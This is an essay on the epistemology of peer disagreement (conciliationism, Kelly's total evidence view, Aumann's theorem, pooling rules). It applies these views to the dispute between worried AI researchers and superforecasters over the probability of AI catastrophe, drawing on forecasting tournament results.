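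Being very confident isn't enough to justify holding your view against a peer's either. In another of Christensen's examples, your friend holds one of a million lottery tickets, and each ticket's entry in the draw is the sum of three long numbers printed on it. You add up her numbers and the total doesn't match the winning number, so you are more than 99.9999% sure that she has lost. Then she does the addition herself and announces that she has won. If she isn't joking, one of you has added wrongly, and it could just as well be you, so your confidence should fall a long way. Similarly, Paul's 99.9% confidence that there will be no catastrophe does not by itself justify keeping his view when Ines disagrees, because that depends on how reliable his reasoning is.

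A more serious objection is that people's mistakes are normally evidence about their reliability. If a colleague got a simple point of logic wrong last week, you could count that against her reliability when she disagrees with you about something else today. It seems odd that you can't do the same with a mistake she makes in today's disagreement. Conciliationists can reply that when the mistake is about simple logic, you usually have other support for your view, because almost everyone else agrees with you. On a question that divides informed people, you have no such support, so you have to assume your view is correct in order to call hers a mistake.

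### Would you have to give up every controversial opinion?

Informed people disagree about most political, moral and philosophical questions. If you had to give all their views equal weight, you would apparently have to suspend judgement on nearly everything interesting. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness. Some philosophers have devised exceptions to conciliationism to protect ordinary empirical knowledge.

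His own reply is that you have fewer peers than you think. In his example, Ann and Beth are intelligent, thoughtful friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have discussed related questions, such as whether humans have souls and when doctors may withhold treatment, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of those. So even if Ann sets aside her views on abortion itself, she does not expect Beth to be as likely as she is to get it right. Beth is therefore not her peer on this question, and Ann doesn't have to move halfway towards her view.

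One objection is that Ann is assuming she is right about the related questions. Elga considers whether she should set aside her views on those too and look at the whole cluster of issues. He answers that this would remove so much of her moral outlook that she would have no definite opinion about how reliable Beth is, so the equal weight view would give her no guidance.

This reply makes conciliationism easier to accept, but it has the serious drawback that deeper disagreements require less of each person. People who differ on one question must compromise, but they can dismiss each other's views if they differ on twenty related ones. Elga accepts that you will mostly defer to people who already think as you do, though he adds that his view still requires far more deference than most people show. Sceptics and worried researchers also disagree about several connected questions, so either side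 could use Ann's reasoning against the other.

### Kelly's case for standing firm

In his earlier defence of the steadfast view, Kelly denied that the two sides are in the same position. You and a peer may be equally clever and well informed, but if the evidence in fact supports your conclusion, you have evaluated it better than she has on this occasion, and that is a relevant difference. You needn't think you are the better judge in general, just as a chess player needn't be stronger than her opponent to win a game.

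Kelly also questioned why it should matter whether anyone actually disagrees. Philosophers are divided on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to take one box or two. He imagines a world with exactly the same arguments, where everyone happens to find the case for taking one box more convincing. He doubts that a student there should be more confident than a student here, since both have studied the same arguments. A tyrant could also produce agreement on taking two boxes by killing everyone who favoured one, but that agreement would be no reason to take two.

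Christensen replies that although we always knew we could be wrong, a peer's actual disagreement makes it more likely that we are. This evidence counts even if we have made no mistake. Suppose a doctor works out a patient's dose and then learns that someone gave her a drug that causes 99% of people to get such calculations wrong. She should have a colleague check the dose, even if she is in the 1% whom the drug doesn't affect. The tyrant example is no problem for this reply, because killing people who disagree does not remove the evidence that they disagreed.

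Kelly accepted much of this in his later paper. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to several colleagues, one after another. Each independently calls it unsound. Her proof is sound, but she should no longer be practically certain of it. If the group's verdict should lower her confidence, the first colleague's verdict should already have lowered it a little.

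Kelly still rejects the equal weight view, because it makes the original evidence irrelevant once people have formed their opinions. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. You arrive at 0.2, and your peer misreads the evidence and arrives at 0.8. If you split the difference, you both end at 0.5, so you have to move as far as your peer even though you read the evidence correctly. In another of his cases, the evidence supports only 0.3, but two peers misjudge it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. On the equal weight view, once they compromise on 0.8, they hold exactly the credence they should. Kelly finds it implausible that two people could make a badly supported opinion reasonable just by averaging their credences.

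On Thomas Kelly's total evidence view, what you should believe depends on both the original evidence and people's opinions about it. He compares a person's judgement to litmus paper, which chemists use to test for acid. Both are evidence because they tend to indicate the truth, so there is no reason to count the judgements and ignore everything else. Original evidence as strong as a mathematical proof can outweigh a peer's disagreement. When the original evidence is slight, or a great many peers have judged it independently, their opinions can matter more than your own reasoning about it.

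People rarely form their views completely independently. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that people of his generation who studied philosophy at Oxford nearly all accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while those who studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. Treating each person's view as separate evidence would count the influence of a few teachers many times. The worried participants in the 2023 project also came through a single network, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 11 people who had reached their views separately.

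Kelly also answers the horse-race argument. He thinks how confident you should be in yourself depends on the evidence in each case, so it would be unreasonable to have a general policy of being 70% confident whenever you disagree with someone. In a close race, each of you has only your impression of the finish, and once you have shared these impressions, the evidence is balanced. So you should both suspend judgement, as Elga says.

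The total evidence view seems to be the better account of what the evidence supports, but it is much harder to use. Ines and Paul each believe that they have read the evidence correctly. Whichever of them is right may move less than halfway, but neither can tell by introspection who that is. They also have nothing like the mathematician's proof, since the arguments about AI have many uncertain steps. Both therefore have reason to give the other's judgement considerable weight, though not necessarily exactly as much as their own.

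### Can both of them be reasonable?

Perhaps Ines and Paul don't have to settle who read the evidence correctly, because the evidence allows more than one rational answer. Philosophers call this position permissivism. The opposing view, the uniqueness thesis, holds that any body of evidence supports exactly one rational level of confidence in any claim.

Kelly argues that the equal weight view depends on uniqueness. Suppose your credence in a claim is 0.7 and a peer's is slightly lower. If you both recognise that each figure is a perfectly reasonable response to the evidence, it is hard to see why either of you would have to change. Kelly thinks the uniqueness thesis is false, and notes that it is stricter than most Bayesians would accept. Bayesians treat beliefs as probabilities and start with prior probabilities, the credences you have before considering the evidence. Many of them allow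 a range of reasonable priors, and the most permissive allow any that are consistent with one another.

Christensen finds this kind of tolerance unstable when something important is at stake. In his example, two doctors examine a very sick patient and consider two possible diagnoses. One doctor prefers the simpler diagnosis and gives it a 65% probability. The other, who is more impressed by how well the rival diagnosis fits the data, gives the simpler one only 35%. The treatment for the simpler diagnosis is excruciating. The first doctor can hardly say that the evidence supports her colleague's view just as much as her own, but that she will order the painful treatment anyway because she happens to favor that diagnosis. If she thinks her colleague's way of weighing evidence is generally as accurate as her own, she has no reason to expect hers to be more accurate this time.

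He accepts that a rational credence could be a range rather than a single number, but argues that even permissivists should often move towards a peer, because two opinions that are far enough apart probably can't both lie within the reasonable range. Paul starts from how slowly the world usually changes, and Ines from what happened to many species after humans arrived. Both starting points seem sensible, so permissivism could excuse a fair amount of disagreement between them. But their estimates, 0.1% and 20%, differ by a factor of 200. If the evidence really permitted both, we could learn very little from it about the risk, and neither of them could claim that it favoured their own estimate.

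### What Aumann's theorem assumes

People sometimes argue that rational people can't agree to disagree by appealing to a theorem that the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976. As Kelly sets it out, the theorem says that people can't have different credences in the same claim if they meet three conditions. First, they revise their credences by conditionalisation, which means adopting the credence that they previously assigned to the claim on the supposition that the new evidence was true. Second, they have the same priors. Third, their opinions are common knowledge, so each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

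Averaging your estimate with a peer's can throw away evidence that only one of you has. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) gives an example from the computer scientist Hal Finney. Someone flips two coins out of sight. You learn that the first landed heads, and another person learns that the second did. Each of you announces a 50% chance of two heads. Either of you would have announced zero if your coin had landed tails, so you can each infer that the other's coin landed heads. You should therefore both move to 100%, whereas averaging would leave you both at 50%.

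Ines and Paul, by contrast, have spent weeks sharing their evidence, so a surprising number from the other person reveals little that is new. Kelly points out that having common priors amounts to agreeing in advance about what any piece of evidence would show. People who have the same evidence and still disagree almost certainly lack common priors, so Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to them. Later work relaxed some of the theorem's conditions, but Kelly reports that it could not drop the requirement of common priors.

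Real people also revise their credences imperfectly and rarely know one another's exact figures, let alone know that the others know theirs, and so on without end, as the theorem requires. These failures matter less here than the lack of common priors. A defender of uniqueness might say that rational people ought to have common priors, since only one set could be right. That may be so, but the theorem assumes common priors, so it can't show that anyone should have them. The theorem gives Ines a good reason to ask what Paul knows that she doesn't, but it doesn't settle the philosophical dispute that remains once they have told each other everything.

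### Lewis on epistemic modesty

Lewis demands the most deference. He argues that in virtually all cases your credence should depend mostly on what your peers and superiors think, and that your own conviction should count no more than one other peer's. He means this as practical advice as well as theory. He recommends that you find the people most likely to know the answer to a question and adopt their consensus. If they have none, he thinks you shouldn't be confident in any answer.

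In Lewis's main argument, two peers, Adam and Beatrice, disagree about whether a tree is an oak. Adam's credence is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4, and they have discussed all their reasons. A third person, Oliver, knows nothing about the tree but knows that they are peers. He has no reason to prefer either of them, so his best estimate is about 0.6. If they argued about 10,000 trees, Oliver would do better by taking the middle each time than by leaning towards one of them. Adam knows everything Oliver knows about their reliability, so Lewis thinks Adam should also estimate about 0.6.

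Although Adam has also looked at the leaves, Lewis argues that Adam's 0.8 already takes them into account. If Adam takes the average and then adjusts it towards his own view of the leaves, he counts them twice. Kelly's total evidence view implies that if the leaves really do show that the tree is an oak, and Adam has seen this, then Oliver has less evidence than Adam and isn't a good model for him. The disagreement here depends on whether Adam can rely on his own reading of the evidence when he knows that an equally good judge has read it differently.

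Lewis adds that if people's guesses scatter independently around the truth, the typical error of their average falls with the square root of the number of guesses. The average of ten guesses is about three times as accurate as a single guess, and the average of 100 is ten times as accurate. But more guesses don't reduce an error that everyone shares. If most AI researchers were too optimistic about their own field, surveying more of them would make the average more precise, but it would still be too optimistic.

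He is also suspicious of people's excuses for not deferring. If you can show that ideology biases the experts in a field, you still have to show that you are less biased, and by enough to make up for knowing less. If you think you have an argument that the experts have missed, you can show it to them, and if they are unimpressed, it was probably weaker than you thought. These tests apply to both sides of the AI debate. Worried researchers sometimes say that most of the field hasn't thought hard about the danger, and sceptics sometimes say that the worried belong to a social movement. Even if both claims are true, neither is enough to show that the speaker is more reliable.

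If everyone simply deferred, nobody would discover anything. Lewis therefore separates your credence "by my lights" from your credence all things considered. Ines could say that her own analysis gives 20%, and keep defending it, while planning her life around a lower figure that accounts for everyone else's views. He recommends telling others the first number. Suppose Adam says 0.8, while Beatrice and a third peer, Charlie, each arrive at 0.4 independently. The average is about 0.53. But if Beatrice has already moved to 0.6 out of respect for Adam and reports that instead, Charlie will calculate an average of 0.6, because Adam's opinion has been counted one and a half times. A survey of AI researchers can overcount opinions in the same way if some report their own analysis and others report what they think after listening to colleagues.

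This kind of modesty is hardest to follow when it's unclear whom to defer to. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s wondering whether far more powerful explosives were possible. Most explosives experts would have said no, while the physicists building the atomic bomb would have said yes. To choose between them, you have to know something about the question itself, and so use some of the judgement you were supposed to set aside. Lewis admits strong modesty does worse in such cases, but thinks it often still does better than relying on yourself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz, two writers who are very worried about AI, reject this kind of modesty altogether.

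### Does conciliationism undermine itself?

Many good philosophers reject conciliationism, so a conciliationist who regards them as peers should lose confidence in it. Weatherson (2013) raises this objection to the equal weight view in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*.

Christensen has accepted some of what conciliationism implies for his own belief in it. In an interview with 3:16 AM, he said he was significantly less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists endorsed it. He also admitted, jokingly, that he was probably a bit more confident than the view allowed.

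Lewis proposes exempting the rule from itself, so that you should be modest about everything except modesty. He concedes that this is inelegant. The exemption has a rationale, since a rule can't guide anyone if it requires them both to follow it and to abandon it, but it looks suspiciously convenient. A steadfast philosopher could ask why conciliationists may stand firm on the disagreement that matters most to them when Ines and Paul may not stand firm on theirs. Lewis also observes that many other theories, including theories about how to act when you are unsure which moral view is right, run into trouble when people apply them to themselves, which makes the problem less embarrassing but doesn't solve it.

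Even if the objection works, it shows only that you shouldn't be confident in conciliationism, which could still be true. You would also still have some reason to compromise. Suppose Ines thinks it is 50% likely that she should average with Paul and go to 10%, and 50% likely that she may stay at 20%. If she gives each recommendation equal weight, she ends at 15%. It would be strange if being unsure whether to move towards Paul's estimate entitled her to ignore it, though philosophers disagree about whether this kind of weighting is the right way to handle doubts about a rule.

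### How far to move on a yes-or-no question

How far you should move depends on how reliable each person is. Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no before anyone gives an opinion, and you are right 80% of the time. By yourself, you should be 80% confident in your answer, which is odds of 4 to 1. Then someone whose mistakes are independent of yours gives the opposite answer.

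If she is also right 80% of the time, her answer counts 4 to 1 against you. The two cancel, and your confidence falls to 50%. If she is right only 60% of the time, her answer counts 3 to 2 against you. Dividing your odds of 4 to 1 by 1.5 gives 8 to 3, or about 73%. So even a much less reliable person should move you a little. Three such people, independent of one another, would bring you down to 54%, and a fourth would bring you to 44%, so you should then lean towards their answer.

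These figures fit the restaurant and racecourse examples better than the AI dispute. Ines and Paul would give the same yes-or-no answer, so to reach a compromise between them we need a rule for pooling their probabilities.

### How far to move between 20% and 0.12%

The simplest rule is to average the two final medians from the 2023 project, 20% and 0.12%, which gives about 10%.

Another rule takes the geometric mean of the two sides' odds, which is the square root of their product. Odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and a probability of 0.12% is odds of about 0.0012. Their geometric mean is about 0.0173, which corresponds to a probability of 1.7%. This is about a sixth of the simple average, although both rules treat the two sides equally.

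The rules differ in how they handle very small numbers. If the sceptics had said one in a million instead of 0.12%, the simple average would still be 10%, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.7% to 0.05%. The geometric mean therefore reflects the sceptics' real opinion better, but a carelessly extreme figure also distorts it more. If a single forecaster said zero, the geometric mean would be zero, whatever everyone else thought.

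The geometric mean gives the same result whether people pool their estimates before or after they learn something new. Suppose both groups see evidence that triples their odds of catastrophe. The geometric mean is then 4.9% in either order, while simple averaging gives 25% if they pool first and about 22% if they update first. This is a good reason to prefer the geometric mean when people share their evidence, but it isn't decisive, because a consistent rule can still give too much weight to an extreme opinion. The equal weight view doesn't settle which rule to use. Elga says it does not in general mean averaging people's probabilities, and Lewis treats averaging as only an approximation to a better rule that nobody has yet worked out.

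The sceptics have to raise their estimate whichever rule they use. Even with the geometric mean, it rises by a factor of about 14, while the worried side's falls by a factor of about 12. Expert disagreement, which people sometimes cite as a reason to worry less about AI, therefore gives anyone who starts near 0.12% a reason to worry more.

Even a much weaker form of conciliationism would require large changes. Elga describes an "extra weight view", on which you may count your own opinion for more than a peer's. Suppose each side counts its own figure three times as heavily as the other's:

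| Rule | Worried side moves from 20% to | Sceptics move from 0.12% to |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average, equal weights | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds, equal weights | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Simple average, own view counts three times | 15% | 5.1% |
| Geometric mean of odds, own view counts three times | 6.2% | 0.45% |

In the project itself, the worried group's median fell by five percentage points over the eight weeks, which matches the smallest fall in the table. The sceptics' median rose by only 0.02 points, far less than any rise in the table. So either the sceptics gave the worried group's views very little weight, perhaps because they didn't regard its members as peers, or they had already allowed for the disagreement beforehand. The second explanation could partly account for the small rise, since most of the sceptics surely knew that the other camp existed. But if they had fully allowed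 for the disagreement, the two groups should have started much closer together.

### Suspending judgement is not the same as 50%

Feldman's advice was to suspend judgement. Kelly follows a common convention and represents perfect agnosticism about a claim as a credence of 0.5. This works for the horse race, where there are two horses and no reason to favour either, but it fails in general. Suppose you have no idea whether AI will cause a catastrophe by sudden takeover, by gradual collapse, or not at all. You can't give 50% to each, because the total would be 150%. And if you gave 50% to a catastrophe by 2060 and 50% to a catastrophe by 2100, you would be certain that none would happen in the 40 years between.

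It would also be very odd if Ines and Paul both had to become more worried than either was before, just because they disagreed. This doesn't happen in Kelly's own example of splitting the difference, where an atheist with a credence of 0.1 in God's existence and an agnostic at 0.5 should both move to 0.3, which is between their starting points.

One alternative is to give a range, which Christensen mentions in his discussion of uniqueness. A person who suspends judgement between Ines and Paul might say that the risk is between 0.1% and 20%, and refuse to be more precise. That range excludes 50%. If Paul accepted this range, he could no longer say that the risk is too small to matter, which he may not expect.

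## Who counts as a peer about AI risk?

Giving Ines and Paul equal weight makes sense only if they are about equally likely to be right. In *Disagreement: What's the Problem?* (2012), the philosopher Nathan King argues that true peers are rare on any complicated question, and that even someone who has found a peer will seldom have good reason to believe it.

### Why peers are hard to find

King uses a definition like Kelly's and compares two pairs of philosophers to show how demanding its requirement of equal evidence is. Mike and Keith specialise in the same problem, trained at similar schools and have debated each other at conferences, yet each knows some arguments the other doesn't. Peter and David have read the same books and papers, and they keep logs to make sure they have spent equal time on the subject. King thinks very few real disagreements are like Peter and David's. If intuitions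 count as evidence, even Peter and David don't have equal evidence, because describing an intuition to someone doesn't give it to them.

The 2023 project came closer to Peter and David's case than most disputes do, but people in ordinary arguments about AI are much less equal in what they know. Someone at a leading AI company may have used models that outsiders have never seen, while an outsider may know far more about how governments respond to disasters.

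People can also share evidence but differ in what they trust. In another of King's examples, Smith believes *The National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, and Jones believes *The New York Times*. Even if both read both papers every day, Jones would be right more often. The worried participants in 2023 were more willing than the sceptics to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. The side that is right about such arguments is probably the better judge of AI risk, but there is no agreed way to tell which side that is.

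King defends his strict standard against the objection that near equals should count as peers. He argues that a small difference in evidence can decide a case. For example, two detectives, Holmes and Mason, have the same evidence, except that only Holmes has the clue that proves the defendant guilty. On a loose definition they are peers, but Holmes can reasonably ignore Mason. This reply has less force if peers are people who are equally likely to be right, because the clue makes Holmes more likely to be right, so he and Mason aren't peers. But King's point about knowing who your peers are still holds on this definition. The most straightforward way to find out whether two people are equally reliable is to compare their track records, which are often hard to find and don't exist for human extinction.

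King thinks this doesn't entitle Ines and Paul to ignore each other. Not knowing which of them has the better evidence or judgement may be enough to threaten their beliefs. He suggests a principle that applies whether or not the two people are peers: if you know that someone disagrees with you, and you have no reason to think you are better placed than she is to be right, then your belief isn't rational. On this principle, Ines can't defend her 20% by saying that Paul might not be her peer. She needs some reason to think she is the better judge. King leaves open how strong the reason must be and whether it has to be independent of the dispute.

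### What each group knows

In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey quotes the philosopher Alvin Goldman's definition of an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. Nobody clearly meets this standard for AI catastrophe. A cardiologist can learn by comparing patients who die with those who survive, but there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from. The subject also spans computer science, economics, politics and war, so no single profession covers it.

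Lackey also points out that when people disagree widely about a subject, they tend to disagree about who the experts are. She cites McGrath's observation that experts are easiest to identify when there is an independent check, meaning an uncontroversial way to test whether someone is reliable on the subject. Without one, an outsider can only compare what the supposed experts know.

Machine learning researchers know how today's systems work and where they fail. Their work constantly tests this knowledge, because they can see whether a new method improves a system, but it doesn't test their opinions about what goals a much more capable system would have or how society would cope with it. Many have hardly considered these questions, and only about a fifth of the AI experts in Field's survey had heard of instrumental convergence.

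AI safety researchers know these arguments far better. Goldman distinguishes a field's primary questions, which it exists to answer, from secondary questions about the state of the evidence and what leading researchers make of it. Safety researchers are experts on the secondary questions about AI catastrophe, even if nobody is yet an expert on the primary one. But many chose the work because they were already worried, and if they overestimate the danger, their daily work may not correct them.

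Superforecasters have the opposite strengths. Most of those on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence agency. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. But the tournaments dealt mainly with world affairs, and the year 2100 is more than 70 years away. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, superforecasters also spent longer on each survey, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 44 for the experts.

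Economists know how earlier technologies spread, what held them back and how businesses adapted. This knowledge helps most if AI turns out to resemble those technologies, which is one of the things Ines and Paul disagree about.

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it differ little between professions. The panel includes 61 computer scientists, 66 economists, 57 people from industry and 96 policy specialists, and the differences between these groups are rarely statistically significant. Since individual panellists disagree a great deal, most of the disagreement must be within professions, so you can't settle who is right by deciding which profession to trust.

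### The 2025 accuracy study

Part of the 2022 tournament does provide an independent check, because participants forecast many near-term events as well as distant catastrophes. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. Those 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute summarised the results in September 2025 in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

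Overall, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between the middle of a group and its bottom 3%.

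However, the individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules: predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

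Both groups badly underestimated AI. The study compared the probabilities they had given to what actually happened on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
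| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, giving each outcome between about two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, you could multiply these ratios, and the evidence would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, and anyone who missed it would probably have been wrong about every test. Treated as a single surprise, the results favour the experts' forecasts by only about 3 to 1.

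Experts were less accurate than superforecasters about climate technology, however. Experts expected clean hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual figure was $7.50. Experts also predicted that machines would be removing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, about twice the superforecasters' figure and 60 times the true one. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, so their greater accuracy about AI may partly reflect a general optimism about their own subjects.

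The tournament's experts may have had little expertise in machine learning. In extracts from his account in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, recalls meeting nobody with substantial expertise in the field, although he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants. It seemed to him that the organisers had chosen experts for having a respectable publication on some catastrophic risk. If he is right, we can learn little from the study about how machine learning researchers would have done.

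The institute hoped to learn whether people who forecast the near future well hold particular views about the distant future. Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of any long-term risk, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants therefore doesn't clearly support either Ines or Paul. There could still be a connection for AI alone, since only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and others were about energy and weapons.

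### A forecast about mathematics

A more recent test is a forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous unsolved problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one. In August and September of that year, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert estimates of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters gave nearly the same figures. Individual experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

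On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium problems, that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check, certified it as correct the next day. That summer, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, leading human and AI forecasters had given a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem in 2026.

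These forecasts look worse than they were, because some of the low numbers reflected the prize rules. The panel's question required the Clay Institute to report a solution, and a majority of five specialists to agree that the AI's contribution was important and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on the panel, explains his forecast of 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2027 figure was so low because the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it accepts a solution. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the Clay Institute's president as saying it hasn't yet decided about the prize. If it keeps to its timetable, the 2027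 question could resolve as "no", and forecasters who gave "yes" almost no chance would get excellent scores even though AI did the work in 2026.

Even without this complication, one event shows very little about calibration, which is the match between a forecaster's probabilities and how often things happen. The proof favours someone who said 50% for 2030 over someone who said 10% by 5 to 1, but it favours Mayland's 40% over the median expert's 20% by only 2 to 1. You would need many events to tell whether those a person calls 10% likely happen 10% of the time or more like 30%. Out of 20, you would expect about two to happen in the first case and six in the second, and even then luck could hide the difference.

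Forecasts of AI's abilities have tended to be too cautious. The proof is stronger evidence of this when combined with the earlier misses, but how much stronger is disputed. Some forecasting specialists told Astral Codex Ten that the underestimates since 2022 might amount to one large mistake, because all AI abilities tend to advance together. Others suspect that good forecasters' usual method of starting from how often something has happened before and adjusting slightly works unusually badly for AI. The second view looks somewhat stronger, because forecasters who had already seen AI beat expectations several times still guessed too low in the summer of 2026.

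### From test scores to extinction

Suppose Ines accepts all this and concludes that Paul is a poor judge of AI progress. She still has to show that this makes him a poor judge of the chance of extinction. His 0.1% estimate depends on his views about how quickly AI will improve, what goals it will have and how people will respond, and the test scores are direct evidence only about the first.

To help separate these, the tournament's organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas, would exist by 2070. On that assumption, the median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of extinction rose from 0.38% to 1%, still well below the experts' original 3%. So most of the gap would have remained even if the superforecasters had been told that AGI was coming within 50 years. An earlier date might have raised their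 estimate further, since it would leave less time to prepare.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by April and May 2026, when the survey was run, superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI more than experts had. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree by 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the superforecasters expected it around 2047 and the experts around 2050. The superforecasters also thought AI would manage eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. Yet a few weeks later they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2.4%, about half the experts' 5%. Since the superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts did, such an expectation can't explain their lower estimate.

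Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, noticed a similar division in the original tournament. Experts and superforecasters reached similar answers where there was plenty of past data, as with natural pandemics and global warming, but diverged over things that had never happened, such as engineered pandemics and AI disasters. A good record on questions with plenty of data shows that someone can read a trend or a base rate (how often something has happened in the past), but much less about how well they will predict events that have no base rate. Research on long-range forecasting can't yet tell us who predicts such events well, because most of it covers short periods. Alexander mentions a single study of forecasts that looked 25 years ahead.

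Short-range accuracy is still relevant to estimates of the risk. The panel's experts thought rapid progress to 2030 would make a catastrophe five times as likely as slow progress would, so a forecaster who wrongly expected slow progress probably underestimates the risk. That is a reason for Paul to raise his figure somewhat, perhaps to double or triple it, but it can't justify a move from 0.1% to 20%.

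A better test will come in 2030. One tournament question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' by less than 1.1 to 1, which would tell us little about which group forecasts better.

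### Should worried researchers ignore superforecasters?

Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks superforecasters' opinions about AI risk should barely change your own. He lists four good reasons to defer to someone. The person may have a visibly good record on that exact subject, or belong to a profession that strongly selects for true beliefs, as mathematics does because others can check its results. They may also keep giving you arguments that you can see are right, or be honest and much smarter than you.

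Larsen thinks superforecasters don't qualify as peers on any count. They have repeatedly underestimated AI's test scores, and their success in geopolitics doesn't seem to carry over. Becoming a superforecaster is also much less selective than becoming a mathematician. Those he has talked to seemed sensible but not well informed about AI, and tended to argue that new technologies have rarely threatened humanity with extinction. Larsen thinks this is the wrong comparison, because an AI far more capable than people would be more like a new and more intelligent species than a new technology. He also doesn't think superforecasters are so much smarter than everyone else that their opinion should count for that reason alone.

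The best reply is that nobody else passes these tests either. A forecast of AI catastrophe depends on regulation, on how quickly businesses and armies adopt AI, and on what the technology can do, and no one has a proven record on all three. Safety researchers may well have the better record on the third. But the superforecasters' unreliability would not by itself justify giving the researchers' view more weight. King's principle implies that Ines needs a reason to think she is better placed than Paul, and his being badly placed isn't enough.

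Larsen's appeal to arguments also looks circular. He rejects the superforecasters' reasoning because he finds it weak, but whether it is weak is much of what the two sides disagree about. He answers that he is only asking whether they give him one particular reason to defer, namely arguments he finds convincing, and that they don't. That is fair, but it shows only that their arguments give him no reason to defer, not that they are wrong. To dismiss their opinion altogether, he has to rely on their record, which mostly concerns the speed of AI progress.

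The conclusion "hardly at all" also needs strong support. Disagreement from a much less reliable person should normally still lower your confidence a little, unless their opinion is no better than a coin toss or adds nothing to reasons you had already taken into account. Larsen could try to argue that the disagreement adds nothing, since he knows the argument from past technologies well. But experienced forecasters have also judged how much weight that argument deserves, and their judgement is itself some evidence.

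Lackey distinguishes between treating an expert as an authority, whose word replaces your own reasons, and as an adviser, whose word you weigh along with everything else. Larsen's tests make sense for an authority, because handing over your judgement completely to the wrong person is a disaster. But an adviser can be worth hearing without passing any of those tests.

Alexander's own response to the tournament was closer to this. He had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, and the tournament's figures were far lower. He felt some pressure to defer, but McCluskey's account of the other superforecasters' arguments made them seem less impressive, and he lowered his estimate to about 20–25%. He noted that the experts and superforecasters had hardly deferred to one another either.

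### Why headcounts mislead

Several informed people who disagree with you can make it likely that you are wrong, even if each of them is less reliable than you. Suppose again that you are right 80% of the time, and that five people, each right 60% of the time, all disagree with you. If they reached their answers independently, your confidence should fall to about 35%.

Suppose that only one of the five thought about the question and the other four copied her. Their answers would have been the same whether she was right or wrong, so they add no evidence. Only her answer counts against you, which leaves you about 73% confident. Five people disagree with you in both cases, but when four of them copied the fifth, you should become only slightly less sure instead of changing your mind.

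Real groups usually fall somewhere between complete independence and pure copying. If each of the other four had an even chance of copying and otherwise thought for themselves, your confidence should fall to about 61%. A colleague who adopts someone else's argument also adds some evidence if she read it carefully and would have objected to a bad one.

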